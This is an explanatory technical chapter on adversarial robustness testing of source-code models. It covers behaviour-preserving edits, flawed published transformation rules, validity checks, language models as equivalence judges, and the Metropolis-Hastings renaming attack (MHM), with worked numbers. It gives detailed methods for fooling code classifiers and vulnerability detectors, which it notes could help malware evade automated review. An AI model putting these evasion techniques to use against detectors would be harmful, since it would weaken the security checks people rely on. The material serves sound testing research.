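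A single edit can change many features at once. For example, moving a variable's declaration to a later line changes both the neighbouring tokens and parts of the syntax tree. Some models also weight their features so that a small change affects many of them. When Quiring and colleagues attacked two authorship models, they usually added, removed or changed fewer than five lines in programs that averaged 74 lines. Against one of the models, these edits typically altered about half of the features.

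An attacker who has chosen a feature vector has no general way to compute a program from it, and such a program may not exist. For example, no valid Java program matches a vector that counts one `else` and no `if`.

The attacker therefore has to move from one valid program to another and see how the model responds. Names allow a partial shortcut because, once the structure is fixed, every suitable name gives a valid program. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore try out sequences of structural edits and use gradients only to choose the names. A black-box tester can divide the work in the same way but has to choose the names by trial. The number of possible sequences grows quickly with the number of steps. With eight kinds of edit and five steps, there are 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences, even before choosing names.

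### Rules, borrowed edits and generated rewrites

Edits can come from fixed rules, from other programs, or from a language model.

Fixed rules are the easiest to trust. A tester can work out once when a rule is safe and then apply it to thousands of programs, although published rules sometimes omit a condition. Fixed rules lack variety, however, because the rule for `for` loops always produces the same kind of `while` loop. How natural the rewritten code looks depends on the rule. Quiring and colleagues avoided junk code and unusual syntax, and 15 people who tried to tell the rewritten files from untouched ones were right 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A rule that turns 8 into `(10 - 2)` would be much easier to spot.

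Borrowing from another program makes the edits more relevant to a particular mistake. *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (Tian, Chen and Jin, 2023) presents CODA, which looks for programs that resemble the one under attack but have a different label. In the paper's example, CodeBERT correctly labels a sorting function "sort" with 96.52% confidence. CODA borrows from a function that checks for palindromes. That function uses `while` loops, so CODA turns the sorting function's `for` loops into `while` loops. It also renames `a` and `n` to `t` and `len`, the only two names that occur in the palindrome function but not in the sorting function. CodeBERT then labels the sorting function "palindrome" with 90.88% confidence.

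CODA copies names and structural preferences from other programs, but not their working code, so its edits are about as safe as those of fixed rules. Real programmers also chose the names, though for a different purpose. CODA reduces this mismatch by first trying the pairs of names that are closest in meaning. Its main drawback is that Tian and colleagues take the other programs from the target model's training set, which an outsider with black-box access would not have.

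Borrowing whole pieces of code is riskier. Vahdat Pour and colleagues decided against splicing programs together, a standard step in genetic algorithms, because the results often do not even compile. Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns*, avoid the danger to the program's behaviour by inserting their material as dead code. They give the target model a set of programs and look for fragments of syntax tree that are common among programs with one predicted label and rare among the rest. For a fragment P and two groups of programs, they count the pairs that P fails to tell apart:

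failures(P) = (group 0 without P × group 1 without P) + (group 0 with P × group 1 with P)

Suppose each group has ten programs. A fragment found in nine programs of the first group and one of the second gives 1 × 9 + 9 × 1 = 18 failures. A fragment found in five programs of each group gives 25 + 25 = 50 failures and is useless for this purpose. The method gives priority to fragments with fewer failures. It needs the model's predictions but not the correct labels, so an attacker without the labels can use it. The fragments contain structure without details, so a separate language model fills in names and operators that suit the program.

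Strike, the attack that Duan and colleagues published in 2026, uses a language model for all its structural edits. It divides the program into small blocks and prompts the model to rewrite each one by inserting dead code, replacing a control structure or reordering statements. The instructions limit dead code to one to four lines that look like a developer's temporary checks, and forbid output, calls to external methods and changes to existing variables. Duan and colleagues argue that fixed rules are inflexible and that borrowed edits may not suit the surrounding code, whereas the model writes each edit for the block it is changing.

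Generated rewrites therefore offer the most variety and probably the best fit, but the weakest guarantee that behaviour is preserved. A language model can fail to follow an instruction or wrongly treat two statements as independent. Strike discards rewrites that the parser rejects and prefers those whose embeddings are close to the original block's. Neither filter establishes that the behaviour is the same, and Duan and colleagues do not claim formal equivalence. For example, if `<` is changed to `<=`, the block still parses and is almost identical to the original, but a loop may run once too often.

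For renaming, a tester can combine the advantages of rules and language models by having a model suggest the new name and a fixed procedure do the renaming. A bad suggestion then produces an odd name, which is a much smaller problem than a change in the program's behaviour. *HEJ-Robust* works this way and changes only one name per program to control the strength of the test. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025), which tests the translation of C programs into Rust, also combines rules and language models. Some of its new names come from translating the old ones into German and back.

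### A short guide to choosing

The task determines which edits make a fair test:

| Task | Good edits to start with | Edits that need care |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality classification, clone detection | All seven kinds | Heavy rewriting, if "clone" means similar text |
| Vulnerability detection | Renaming, loop rewrites, dead code away from the flaw | New types, constants or library calls, which may remove the flaw |
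| Summarisation, method naming | Loop, branch and expression rewrites | Renaming and added messages, because words are legitimate evidence |
| Authorship attribution | Library calls, declarations, names, loops | Many edits at once, which may erase the author's style |
| Program repair | Renaming, added log lines | Edits to the faulty lines |

For vulnerability detection, widening a variable from `int` to `long` might prevent the overflow that made the function unsafe, which would invert the function's correct label.

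The tester's access to the model affects how many versions of an edit are worth trying. With score-based access, edits that have many possible versions, such as renaming and inserting dead code, are a good choice because the tester can use the model's probabilities to choose between versions. With answer-only access, the tester can sensibly start by applying a small set of fixed rules wherever they fit, which takes one query per rewritten program.

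Naturalness matters most when the test is meant to predict everyday errors. Such a test should use plausible names and ordinary refactorings, and leave out junk code and constants disguised as arithmetic. A security test should include those edits too, because a malware writer can use them freely if only a machine will inspect the code. If a person will also review the code, suspicious-looking edits may alert the reviewer even when they fool the model.

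## Checking that the transformed program still behaves the same

A changed answer counts against a model only if the rewritten program still does what the original did. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) defines this to mean that, on every possible input, the two programs return the same value or raise the same exception and have the same visible effects, such as printed text. If either program halts, the other must too.

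No program can correctly determine, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave the same. If such a program existed, we could use it to find out whether any given program P that needs no input eventually finishes. We would write program A, which prints 0 and stops, and program B, which runs P, discards its output, then prints 0 and stops. A and B behave the same exactly when P finishes, because B prints nothing if P runs forever. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine whether a program finishes for every possible program.

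An equivalence checker can still be useful if it leaves some pairs of programs undecided, because many pairs are easy to prove equivalent. *Auto-SPT* (2025) searches for the combination of transformations that best evades a clone detector, and returns only a program that an equivalence checker accepts. Confidence that the program's behaviour is unchanged therefore depends on how reliable the checker is.

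Most researchers rely on the design of the transformation to preserve behaviour. Quiring and colleagues note that program equivalence is undecidable, and they try to make each of their rules preserve behaviour as far as possible. Such a rule usually needs side conditions, which a program must meet before the tool can apply the rule, but published rules often omit some of them.

### A loop that never ends

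This Java code adds up the numbers from 0 to 4, except 2:

```
int sum = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < 5; i++) {
    if (i == 2) continue;
    sum += i;
}
```

The result is 0 + 1 + 3 + 4 = 8. The usual rule for turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop moves the increment to the end of the body:

```
int sum = 0;
int i = 0;
while (i < 5) {
    if (i == 2) continue;
    sum += i;
    i++;
}
```

The new loop handles 0 and 1 correctly and reaches i = 2 with a sum of 1. Then `continue` skips the rest of the body, which now includes `i++`, so i stays at 2. Because 2 is less than 5, the loop runs again and reaches the same `continue`, and this repeats forever. In the original, `continue` jumps to the increment in the loop's header, so i becomes 3.

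The rewritten code is valid Java and looks almost the same as the original, but it contains an endless loop. A classifier that no longer labels it as a summing program has therefore not made an error. A vulnerability detector that now flags it may also be right, since an endless loop can make a service stop responding.

The rule should apply only when the loop body contains no `continue` belonging to that loop. (A `continue` belonging to a nested loop is harmless.) Alternatively, the tool can copy the increment before each such `continue`. Asgari and colleagues write that exchanging the two kinds of loop "guarantees that the functionality of the code remains unchanged". Zhang and colleagues make the same claim about all fifteen operators in CloneGen, although the tool works only on syntax.

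### Other rules with missing conditions

CloneGen turns `do { body } while (i < 10);` into one copy of the body followed by `while (i < 10) { body }`. Zhang and colleagues point out that the body still runs once before the test. However, the first copy is now outside the loop, so if it contains a `break` that belonged to the `do` loop, the program usually fails to compile. If another loop surrounds the passage, the program compiles, but the `break` ends the outer loop instead. The tool should apply this rule only when the body has no `break` or `continue` belonging to the `do` loop. In C, it should also reject bodies that declare a `static` variable, because each copy would keep its own value.

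In C and Java, a `switch` continues from the matching case into the next one unless something such as `break` stops it. This is called fall-through. CloneGen's published example has three cases and shows no `break`:

```
switch (a) { case 60: A  case 70: B  default: C }
if (a == 60) A  else if (a == 70) B  else C
```

Suppose A, B and C add 1, 10 and 100 to a total. When `a` is 60, the original runs all three and adds 111, while the rewrite runs only A and adds 1. The example may leave out the `break` statements only to save space, but a tool has to check for them. Every case except the last must end in `break` or `return`, and the tool must delete those final `break` statements. No other `break` may belong to the `switch`. If the tested value comes from a function call, the tool should store the result before the first test, because a chain of `if` statements could make the call several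 times.

Replacing `i++` with `i = i + 1` is safe only when nothing uses the value of the expression. With i = 5, `x = i++` sets x to 5, but `x = i = i + 1` sets it to 6. Similarly, `y = i++ * 2` gives y = 10 and i = 6, but replacing the text gives `y = i = i + 1 * 2`, which sets both to 7. The rule should apply only where `i++` is a statement on its own or the last part of a `for` header. The operand also has to be simple, since rewriting `a[f()]++` would call `f` twice.

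CloneGen deletes print statements with fixed text, on the assumption that they print debugging hints. But the programs in its dataset are solutions to exercises, and a solution to a yes-or-no exercise may print its answer with `printf("YES")`. Even deleting a real debugging message can go wrong:

```
if (a < 0)
    printf("negative");
total = 0;
```

Commenting out the middle line, as CloneGen's example does, makes `total = 0` depend on the `if`. The formal version of the rule avoids this by replacing the statement with an empty pair of braces. The printed text must also not be part of the behaviour the test is meant to preserve.

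Quiring and colleagues acknowledge that one of their rules does not strictly preserve behaviour. It replaces a C++ string, which grows as needed, with a fixed-size array. An array such as `char s[1000]` has room for 999 characters and an end marker. Before C++20, reading a longer word with `cin >> s` writes past the end of the array, while later versions cut the word short. Writing past the end of an array is a security flaw, so in a test of vulnerability detection this edit could make a safe function vulnerable. The rule preserves behaviour only if the text has a guaranteed maximum length, which programming contests often state, and contains no null characters, because `strlen` stops at the first one.

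### What each check can miss

Since rules can be wrong, testers also check the programs that come out.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Side conditions | The dangerous cases that the rule's designer foresaw | Unforeseen cases and bugs in the tool |
| Parsing | Malformed code | Undeclared names, wrong types, any change in behaviour |
| Compiling | Undeclared names and wrong types as well | Valid code that does something else, such as the endless loop |
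| Dependency analysis | Swapped statements that use each other's variables | Links through pointers, files or printed output |
| Running tests | Different results on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and effects the tests do not inspect |
| Human review | In principle, anything | Subtle changes, and most programs in a large test |

Parsing is the weakest of these checks, but it is often the only automatic one, because many datasets consist of single functions that cannot compile without the rest of their project. Some early attacks often produced programs that failed even this check. *CodeAttack* (2022) reports that in small samples of its adversarial programs, 60% of the Java programs, 70% of the C# programs and about 76% of the Python programs were syntactically correct. Two attacks designed for ordinary text had lower rates.

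A dependency analysis finds which statements read or write the same variables. It would allow a tool to swap `*p = 1;` and `x = y;`, which have no variable name in common. But if `p` points to `y`, the swap changes the value of `x`. Swapping two print statements also changes the output, even if they share no variables.

Tests catch changes in behaviour that a compiler cannot, but they need a time limit because an endless loop would otherwise hang the test run. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* defines preserved behaviour strictly, but in practice it requires that every test in a project's test suite has the same outcome before and after the transformation. Quiring and colleagues ran their rewritten programs on the contest's test files, and the output never changed. They add that this cannot guarantee equivalence, because some of the library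 functions they exchange behave differently in rare situations, such as when memory runs out.

Human reviewers can also miss changes in behaviour. Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, describe a bug in IntelliJ IDEA, a widely used Java editor. The original program prints `x[0]` if `c` is true and "ok" otherwise. The editor's tool for moving code into a new function replaced this with the call `g(c, x[0])`. Java evaluates arguments before making a call, so the new program reads `x[0]` even when `c` is false. The array in the example is empty, so the new program crashes instead of printing "ok". The first bug report described this change, but experienced IntelliJ developers did not understand it.

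Researchers often combine several checks. *NatGVD* (2025), an attack on vulnerability detectors, confirmed that every transformed file compiled. Two of its authors then compared 100 randomly chosen files with the originals and found no change in behaviour. A sample of this size could miss rare faults. If 3% of the files were faulty, a random sample of 100 would contain no faulty file about 5% of the time.

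### When researchers tested published operators

In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) tried to reuse other researchers' transformations and found that most of those they tested were unsafe on their data. They collected 28 publications with 94 different transformations. Nineteen of the publications came with code, and the team chose four that had several transformations for C or C++: the project of Quiring and colleagues, the project of Risse and Böhme, RoPGen, which concerns authorship attribution, and NatGen, a model trained to turn artificially rewritten code back into natural code.

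These four projects supplied 39 usable transformations. Hort and colleagues applied them to Devign, a dataset of 27,318 C and C++ functions from open-source projects, and checked up to 20 results of each by hand. They rejected a transformation if any of those results behaved differently from the original function. They rejected 23 of the 39, including every one from NatGen.

One rule moved the declaration of a loop variable into the first of two loops, so the second loop referred to a variable that no longer existed. RoPGen's renaming tool did not account for assembly code, the low-level instructions that some C functions contain.

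A single bad result was enough to reject a transformation, and the original researchers had mostly used other data, so the result does not mean that 59% of the programs in earlier experiments were faulty. Quiring and colleagues, for example, worked with complete contest programs, which are unlikely to contain assembly code. A tester should therefore recheck a transformation taken from earlier work on the new dataset.

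The study also does not prove that the other 16 transformations are safe. A transformation that goes wrong on 10% of functions has a 12% chance of passing 20 random checks (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Still, these 16 changed the predictions of two vulnerability detectors in 49% of cases, so faulty rewrites are unlikely to be the main reason such models' predictions change.

Researchers still borrow from the same sources. *SCRBench*, a benchmark published in October 2026, describes its behaviour-preserving transformations as common practice, and its renaming and dead-code rules follow NatGen's conventions. Its implementation may well be correct, but other researchers' use of similar transformations is not evidence that it is.

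### How far Strike's checks go

Duan and colleagues had more difficulty ensuring that their attack, Strike, preserves behaviour, because a language model writes its structural edits. They do not claim formal equivalence, but they check every final program and count an attack as successful only if the program passes all the checks that apply to it.

When dead code is added, the original statements must stay unchanged, and the new ones may not assign to existing variables, call functions or jump elsewhere. Reordered code must contain exactly the same statements, and any that visibly depend on each other must stay in order. Renaming must be consistent, and new names must not clash with other names. When loops or branches are transformed, the checker compares conditions, bodies, increments and jumps, and marks the program "unverified" if it cannot establish that the behaviour is the same.

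| Edit | Passed | Failed | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 99.58% | 0.19% | 0.23% |
| Dead code | 98.72% | 0.61% | 0.67% |
| Reordering | 97.91% | 0.96% | 1.13% |
| Loops and branches | 92.64% | 1.83% | 5.53% |

Loop and branch rewrites were the most troublesome, as one might expect from the faulty rules above.

Duan and colleagues ran programs only for vulnerability detection, using Juliet, a collection of C test programs with known flaws. They put each rewritten function back into its source file, then compiled and ran both the original and rewritten versions. To pass, a vulnerable program had to fail in the same way as before, and a safe one had to finish normally with the same output. About 88% of the eligible cases gave a reliable result, and 98.4% to 98.8% of those passed. Counting an attack as successful only if it also passed this test lowered the success rate from 97.8–98.8%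 to 96.4–97.6%, depending on the target model.

The correction is small, but the test leaves out about 12% of cases, and two vulnerable programs can fail in the same way while differing in other respects. The training, validation and test sets that Duan and colleagues report also add up to 27,318 functions, exactly the size of Devign, whose functions do not come with Juliet's test programs. This may be a mistake in a table, but anyone relying on the execution results should check it against the team's released code.

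For clone detection and summarisation, the evidence consists of the static checks, embedding similarity and human ratings, which do not establish that the transformed program behaves the same as the original.

### Language models as judges

Gheyi and colleagues tested whether language models could do the checking. They collected 226 bugs in the refactoring tools of three Java editors, Eclipse, IntelliJ IDEA and NetBeans. In 185 cases the tool had produced code that did not compile, and in 41 it had changed the program's behaviour. Each model saw the code before and after and had to say whether the new version compiled and behaved the same. If it reported a change in behaviour, it also had to write a test that gave different results on the two versions. These are the errors from each model's first run:

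| Model | Wrong on behaviour changes (of 41) | Wrong on compilation errors (of 185) | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 41 | 19.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 11 | 6.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 9 | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 0.4% |

A compiler finds compilation errors more reliably than any of these models, so the 41 changes in behaviour matter most to a tester. Some of the errors in that column were faulty tests rather than wrong verdicts, including Gemini's only error, a test that did not compile. Claude's three errors were more serious for anyone using it as a filter, because it judged that the behaviour was preserved when it had changed.

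The results also depend on temperature, the setting that controls the randomness of a model's output. When Gheyi and colleagues set GPT-5.4's temperature to 0, it got 17 of the 41 behaviour changes wrong instead of 3. It reported no change in 15 of those 17. Testers often set the temperature to 0 to make their results repeatable.

The models raised few false alarms. On 50 correct refactorings, GPT-5.4 wrongly reported a problem in 2 cases and GPT-OSS-20B in 7, although GPT-5.4 used more reasoning here than in the main experiment.

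A model's report that behaviour has changed is more useful than a report that it has not, because only the first comes with a test that the tester can run to confirm it. The programs in the study were short, averaging 11 lines. Many of the bug reports had been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training.

The judge is also a source-code model, so it may be open to the same attacks as the target. Gheyi and colleagues found that adding comments, unused variables and similar material to the original programs hardly affected the accuracy of GPT-5.4 or GPT-OSS-20B. But they did not search for edits that would mislead the judge, and an attack might produce some by accident.

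### What invalid programs do to a success rate

Suppose a tester attacks 200 programs that a model labels correctly, and the search reports success on 120. The tester then compiles the 120 programs and runs those that compile on a set of test inputs:

| Programs that remain | Number | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All reported successes | 120 | 60% |
| Those that compile | 90 | 45% |
| Those that also give the same output | 72 | 36% |

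Of the 120 reported successes, 48 (40%) failed a check. Those attacks should stay in the denominator as failures, because the search ran and produced nothing valid. Leaving them out would raise the success rate from 36% (72 of 200) to 47% (72 of 152).

Multiplying the success rate by the overall share of valid programs doesn't solve the problem either. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (2021) does something similar for summaries, multiplying the relative fall in the model's score by the share of adversarial programs that compile. In the invented example, suppose the final programs from the 80 unsuccessful attacks were all valid. Then 152 of the 200 programs would be valid, or 76%, and the product would be 0.60 × 0.76 = 45.6%, well above 36%. The product is too high because the invalid programs are concentrated among the successes. This is likely to happen in practice,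 since a model is more likely to change its answer when the program has become nonsense or now does something else.

Filtering out invalid programs after the search can also make an attack look weaker than it is. A search that stops at the first changed answer may stop at an invalid program when a few more queries would have found a valid one. It is better to check each candidate before sending it to the target model, which also avoids wasting queries on invalid code. If running the tests on every candidate takes too long, the tester can parse or compile each one, run the tests only on those that change the model's answer, and continue the search if a candidate fails.

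## Searching for new names by Metropolis-Hastings sampling

A program that defines five names, each with 1,000 possible replacements, has about 10¹⁵ renamed versions, so a tester can try only a tiny share of them. Choosing versions at random wastes most of the queries because it ignores the model's earlier outputs. The Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM), a black-box attack that Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, uses those outputs to decide which renamings to keep. Its decision rule comes from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard family of statistical methods.

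### Drawing from a distribution that nobody can list

Suppose each item x in a huge collection has a weight, and someone wants to draw items at random so that an item with twice the weight comes up twice as often. The probability of drawing x should then be π(x), its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, and π is called the target distribution. The sum is hard to compute because it requires the weight of every item.

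Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids the sum by moving from item to item. At each step, a proposal suggests a move from the current item x to another item x′, with probability Q(x′|x). An acceptance rule then decides whether to make the move or stay at x. The Metropolis-Hastings rule accepts with probability

α = min{ 1, π(x′) Q(x|x′) / ( π(x) Q(x′|x) ) }

The unknown sum appears in both π(x′) and π(x), so it cancels, and the rule needs the weights of only two items.

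A collection of two items shows why this works. Let A have weight 1 and B weight 3, and let the proposal always suggest the other item. The ratio is 3 for a move from A to B, which the chain always makes, and 1/3 for a move from B to A, which it makes one time in three. Suppose the chain spends 25% of its time at A and 75% at B, in proportion to the weights. At each step, the probability of moving from A to B is then 25%, and the probability of moving from B to A is a third of 75%, which is also 25%, so the shares stay the same. The same balance holds for every pair of items in a larger collection. The two Q terms correct for proposals that suggest some items more often than others.

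The chain settles into these shares from any starting point if it can reach every item and does not go round in a fixed cycle. This may take a very long time.

### The rule for renaming

In *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) applied this method to sentences and used gradients to guide the proposals. MHM uses no gradients, and each of its proposals renames an identifier throughout a program.

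Let p(x) be the probability that the target model gives to the correct label of program x. Zhang and colleagues define the target distribution as

π(x) ∝ 1 − p(x)

for valid programs, and zero for all others. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". A program that the model labels correctly with 99% confidence has weight 0.01, and one whose correct label gets only 10% has weight 0.9. The tester therefore needs score-based access and the correct label.

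Each step of the search has three parts:

1. List the variables and functions that the current program declares, and pick one of them, s, with equal probability.
2. Draw a set of candidate names from a vocabulary, leave out any that the program already declares, and pick one, t, with equal probability.
3. Replace s with t throughout the program, query the model, and accept or reject the result.

Let S(x) be the set of names that the program declares and T(x) the set of candidates. The probability of proposing this renaming is

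Q(x′|x) = 1/|S(x)| × 1/|T(x)|

The reverse move would pick t from the new program and rename it back to s, with probability 1/|S(x′)| × 1/|T(x′)|. A renaming swaps one name for another, so S(x) and S(x′) are the same size and the first factors cancel. Zhang and colleagues assume that the candidate set would be the same in both directions, which cancels the second factors as well. That leaves

α ≈ min{ 1, (1 − p(x′)) / (1 − p(x)) }

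The assumption is not literally true, because the reverse move needs s as a candidate, and T(x) cannot contain s because the program declares it. The error is usually harmless. If the candidates are drawn uniformly at random from N eligible names, each name has an overall chance of 1/N of becoming the proposal in both directions, so the terms cancel exactly.

The exception is an original name that is missing from the vocabulary. The chain could never restore such a name, so Q(x|x′) is zero, and the exact rule would always reject the renaming. One model in the experiment had a vocabulary of only 5,000 entries, so rare names could easily fall outside it. The approximation helps the attack here because it lets the search replace such names.

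The second step also has a gap similar to those in other published transformations. It excludes names that the program declares, but not library names that the program only uses. It could therefore rename a local variable to `printf` in a function that calls `printf`, which would break the program.

### Working through a few steps

The numbers below are invented. When the ratio is below 1, the search draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the renaming if the number is smaller than the ratio.

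| Step | Renaming | p before | p after | Ratio | Random number | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `n` to `len` | 0.95 | 0.90 | 2.0 | not needed | Accept |
| 2 | `a` to `idx` | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.3 | 0.62 | Reject |
| 3 | `a` to `buf` | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0.35 | Accept |
| 4 | `total` to `maxlen` | 0.92 | 0.36 | 8.0 | not needed | Accept |

In step 1, the weight rises from 0.05 to 0.10, so the ratio is 2 and the search accepts the change. In step 2, the weight would fall from 0.10 to 0.03. The search accepts such a change with probability 0.3, but rejects it here, so `a` keeps its name. The change in step 3 also makes the model slightly more confident, but the search accepts it. If the model gives another label a probability above 0.36 after step 4, the program is adversarial.

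The acceptance rule depends on the relative change in 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. A fall in p from 0.99 to 0.98 doubles 1 − p. A rise from 0.56 to 0.60 is four times as large, but it only reduces 1 − p from 0.44 to 0.40, so the search accepts it with probability 0.40/0.44, or about 0.91. MHM is therefore selective while the model is confident and accepts most changes once the model is unsure.

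### What the chain gains

Suppose a program has 1,000 variants. One is adversarial and has weight 0.9, and the other 999 have weight 0.01. The long-run share of steps that the chain spends on the adversarial variant is

0.9 / (0.9 + 999 × 0.01) = 0.9 / 10.89 ≈ 8.3%

The chain picks this variant about 80 times as often as uniform sampling, which would pick it 0.1% of the time. But a tester needs to find the variant only once, and the chain may be no faster at that. If the chain can propose any variant from any other, all the ratios are 1 while it moves among the 999 ordinary variants. It therefore accepts every proposal and has a 1 in 999 chance of hitting the adversarial variant at each step, which is about the same as random guessing. The 8.3% arises because the chain accepts only one in 90 proposals to leave the adversarial variant, so it stays on a program it has already found.

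The chain has a real advantage over random guessing when a program can be partway to fooling the model. Suppose two variables have 100 possible names each, and the model fails only if each has one particular harmful name. The model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 when neither variable has its harmful name, 0.60 when one does, and less than a half when both do. Only one of the 10,000 combinations is adversarial, so random guessing takes about 10,000 queries on average. The chain takes about 540 steps, because once it has found one harmful name, it replaces that name only about once in 80 steps, which often leaves enough time to find the other.

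A search that never accepted a worse program would be faster still in this example, taking about 300 steps. But it would get stuck at any program where every single renaming makes the model more confident, even if two renamings together would fool it. MHM can leave such a program because it sometimes accepts a worse one.

### Short runs

Zhang and colleagues justify their method by its long-run behaviour, but they cap the number of steps to save time. Later researchers set very low limits, of 20 or 50 steps in *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (2022) and 100 steps in the work of Wen and colleagues. A chain that visits at most 100 of 10¹⁵ programs cannot reach its long-run distribution. In practice MHM is a randomised climb towards programs on which the model does worse, so only experiments can show how well it works.

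An acceptance rule that changes over time may work better for short runs. DrLC (2020), in *CodeBERT-Attack / oj-attack / main_attack.py*, offers MHM as a baseline with a default limit of 20 steps, alongside an attack that uses simulated annealing, in which the search becomes less likely to accept a worse program as it goes on. The script accepts a rise in p with probability exp(−(p(x′) − p(x))/T), where T is 0.8ⁿ at step n. For a rise from 0.90 to 0.97, this probability is 92% at step 1 and 0.2% at step 20, whereas under MHM's rule it is 30% throughout.

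The same script collects MHM's replacement names from the target model's training data, but an outsider could take them from any large collection of public code.

### A doubtful line in the algorithm

The derivation divides the new program's weight by the current program's weight. The printed algorithm appears to divide by the original program's weight instead, because its formula contains the plain x, which stands for the original program, rather than the numbered x used for the program at each step.

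The choice of which weight to divide by would change which proposals the search accepts. Suppose the original program had p = 0.95, the search has lowered this to 0.60, and the next proposal would raise it to 0.90. Dividing by the current weight gives 0.10/0.40 = 0.25, so the search would usually reject the move. Dividing by the original weight gives 0.10/0.05 = 2, so the search would accept it and lose most of its progress. In the example of 1,000 variants, if the original is one of the 999 ordinary ones, dividing by its weight would make every ratio at least 1. The chain would then accept every proposal, and the adversarial share would drop back to 0.1%.

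The line is probably a slip in notation. The algorithm is equally imprecise in two other places. It lists the names in x as the ones to choose from, although earlier steps may have replaced some of them, and it uses t for both the step number and the new name.

Code that builds on MHM's supports this reading. In *attack pretrain models of code*, the repository for a later renaming attack called ALERT, Zhou Yang, Jieke Shi and Junda He include the log of a 26-step run against a vulnerability detector. In three steps, the renaming did not change the model's probability, and the logged ratio was 1.000. Dividing by the current weight gives that value, whereas dividing by the original weight would have given between 1.005 and 1.12.

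However, the log also departs from the published rule. Most of its other ratios match neither formula. At one step, the probability of the correct label rises from 0.562 to 0.597, so the formula gives a ratio of 0.92, but the log shows 1.123. At four steps, the program rejects proposals with logged ratios between 0.982 and 0.994, although the rule would accept each at least 98% of the time. Under the rule, the chance of four such rejections is about one in 60 million, so this code seems to reject any proposal whose ratio is below 1.

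The logged run also used 713 queries for 26 steps, or about 27 per step, whereas the printed algorithm needs only one new query per step. *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* reports an average of 457 model calls for each adversarial program that MHM found, which is impossible in 50 steps at one call each. Both implementations evidently try several names at each step. If they then propose the most damaging one, the proposals are no longer uniform, and the terms that cancelled in the derivation no longer cancel. A success rate published for MHM may therefore come from a greedier search than the one in the original paper.

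### The experiment on Open Judge

Zhang and colleagues tested MHM on functionality classification, using 52,000 C and C++ programs from Open Judge, a site where people submit solutions to programming exercises. The dataset had 500 programs for each of 104 exercises. They discarded files that did not parse, removed comments and macros, and replaced every number and piece of quoted text with a placeholder. This left 38,924 programs for training and 9,718 for testing. The placeholders probably made names more important to the models, because a number or an output message can also reveal which exercise a program solves.

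Zhang and colleagues attacked two models. The first was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes the program as a sequence of tokens. The second was ASTNN, which splits the syntax tree into one small tree per statement and was then the most accurate model on this data. For each model, they attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test programs that it had labelled correctly.

| Model | Accuracy on original programs | MHM's success rate |
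|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 92.9% | 71.3% |
| ASTNN | 98.2% | 92.1% |

ASTNN was more accurate than the LSTM but much easier to fool. If the samples are representative, the LSTM would label about 27% of all test programs correctly both before and after the attack (0.929 × 0.287), and ASTNN about 8% (0.982 × 0.079). The syntax tree gave ASTNN no protection, since the names are still at the tree's leaves. MHM draws its names from a vocabulary, so it may also have had more to choose from against ASTNN, whose vocabulary had 8,878 entries to the LSTM's 5,000.

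Zhang and colleagues put the macros, numbers and text back into the adversarial programs. All the programs then compiled and gave the same results as the originals on the available test cases, so the gap in the naming rule caused no visible errors here.

The genetic attack built for natural language keeps a population of 32 altered texts for up to 30 rounds and uses a language model to filter out unlikely results. When it was used on the same LSTM, it produced mostly invalid programs, and its true success rate was 10.3%, compared with 71.3% for MHM.

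Zhang and colleagues trained the language model on Open Judge programs to keep the text plausible, but it hardly helped. The valid share was 11.1% with it and 9.7% without it, because a program can look statistically normal and still use an undeclared variable. The genetic attack could not be used on ASTNN, which has to parse a program before classifying it. The attack also took days, compared with hours for MHM.

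This comparison is weak evidence about genetic search in general, because the baseline replaced words one at a time without regard to the programming language's rules. A genetic search limited to consistent renaming would not have this problem.

### A name that gives away the answer

One program that MHM attacked contained the name `sushu`, the Chinese for "prime number" in Roman letters. MHM changed it to `maxindex`, and the model gave the wrong label.

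The original name had leaked the label. Someone solving an exercise about prime numbers is more likely to call something `sushu` than someone solving a different exercise. A model trained on hundreds of solutions to each exercise can learn this association and rely on it instead of the loops and tests, which are harder to learn from. It will still do well on ordinary test data, because those programs come from the same site and use similar names.

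Zhang and colleagues describe such a name as a useful but non-robust feature, and they define both terms for a task with two labels. Let y be 1 if the program solves the prime-number exercise and −1 if it does not, and let f(x) be 1 if `sushu` occurs in the program and −1 if it does not. The feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) over the data is positive, meaning that name and label usually agree. It is robust if the average stays positive after someone has altered every program in the most damaging permitted way:

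E[ min over permitted x′ of y · f(x′) ] > 0

Renaming makes this impossible because a tester can remove `sushu` from every program about primes and add it to any other program that has a variable to rename. The minimum is therefore −1 each time. A feature based on what the program computes would keep its value, because no permitted edit changes that.

The replacement removed a true clue and supplied a false one. `maxindex` suggests a search for the position of the largest element. MHM also succeeded by renaming `a` to `argc`, which C programmers conventionally use for the number of command-line arguments. The name `a` gives almost no information, so the damage here must have come mainly from the new name. To find out how much a model depends on the original names alone, a tester would have to replace them with neutral ones.

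### How MHM compares with later searches

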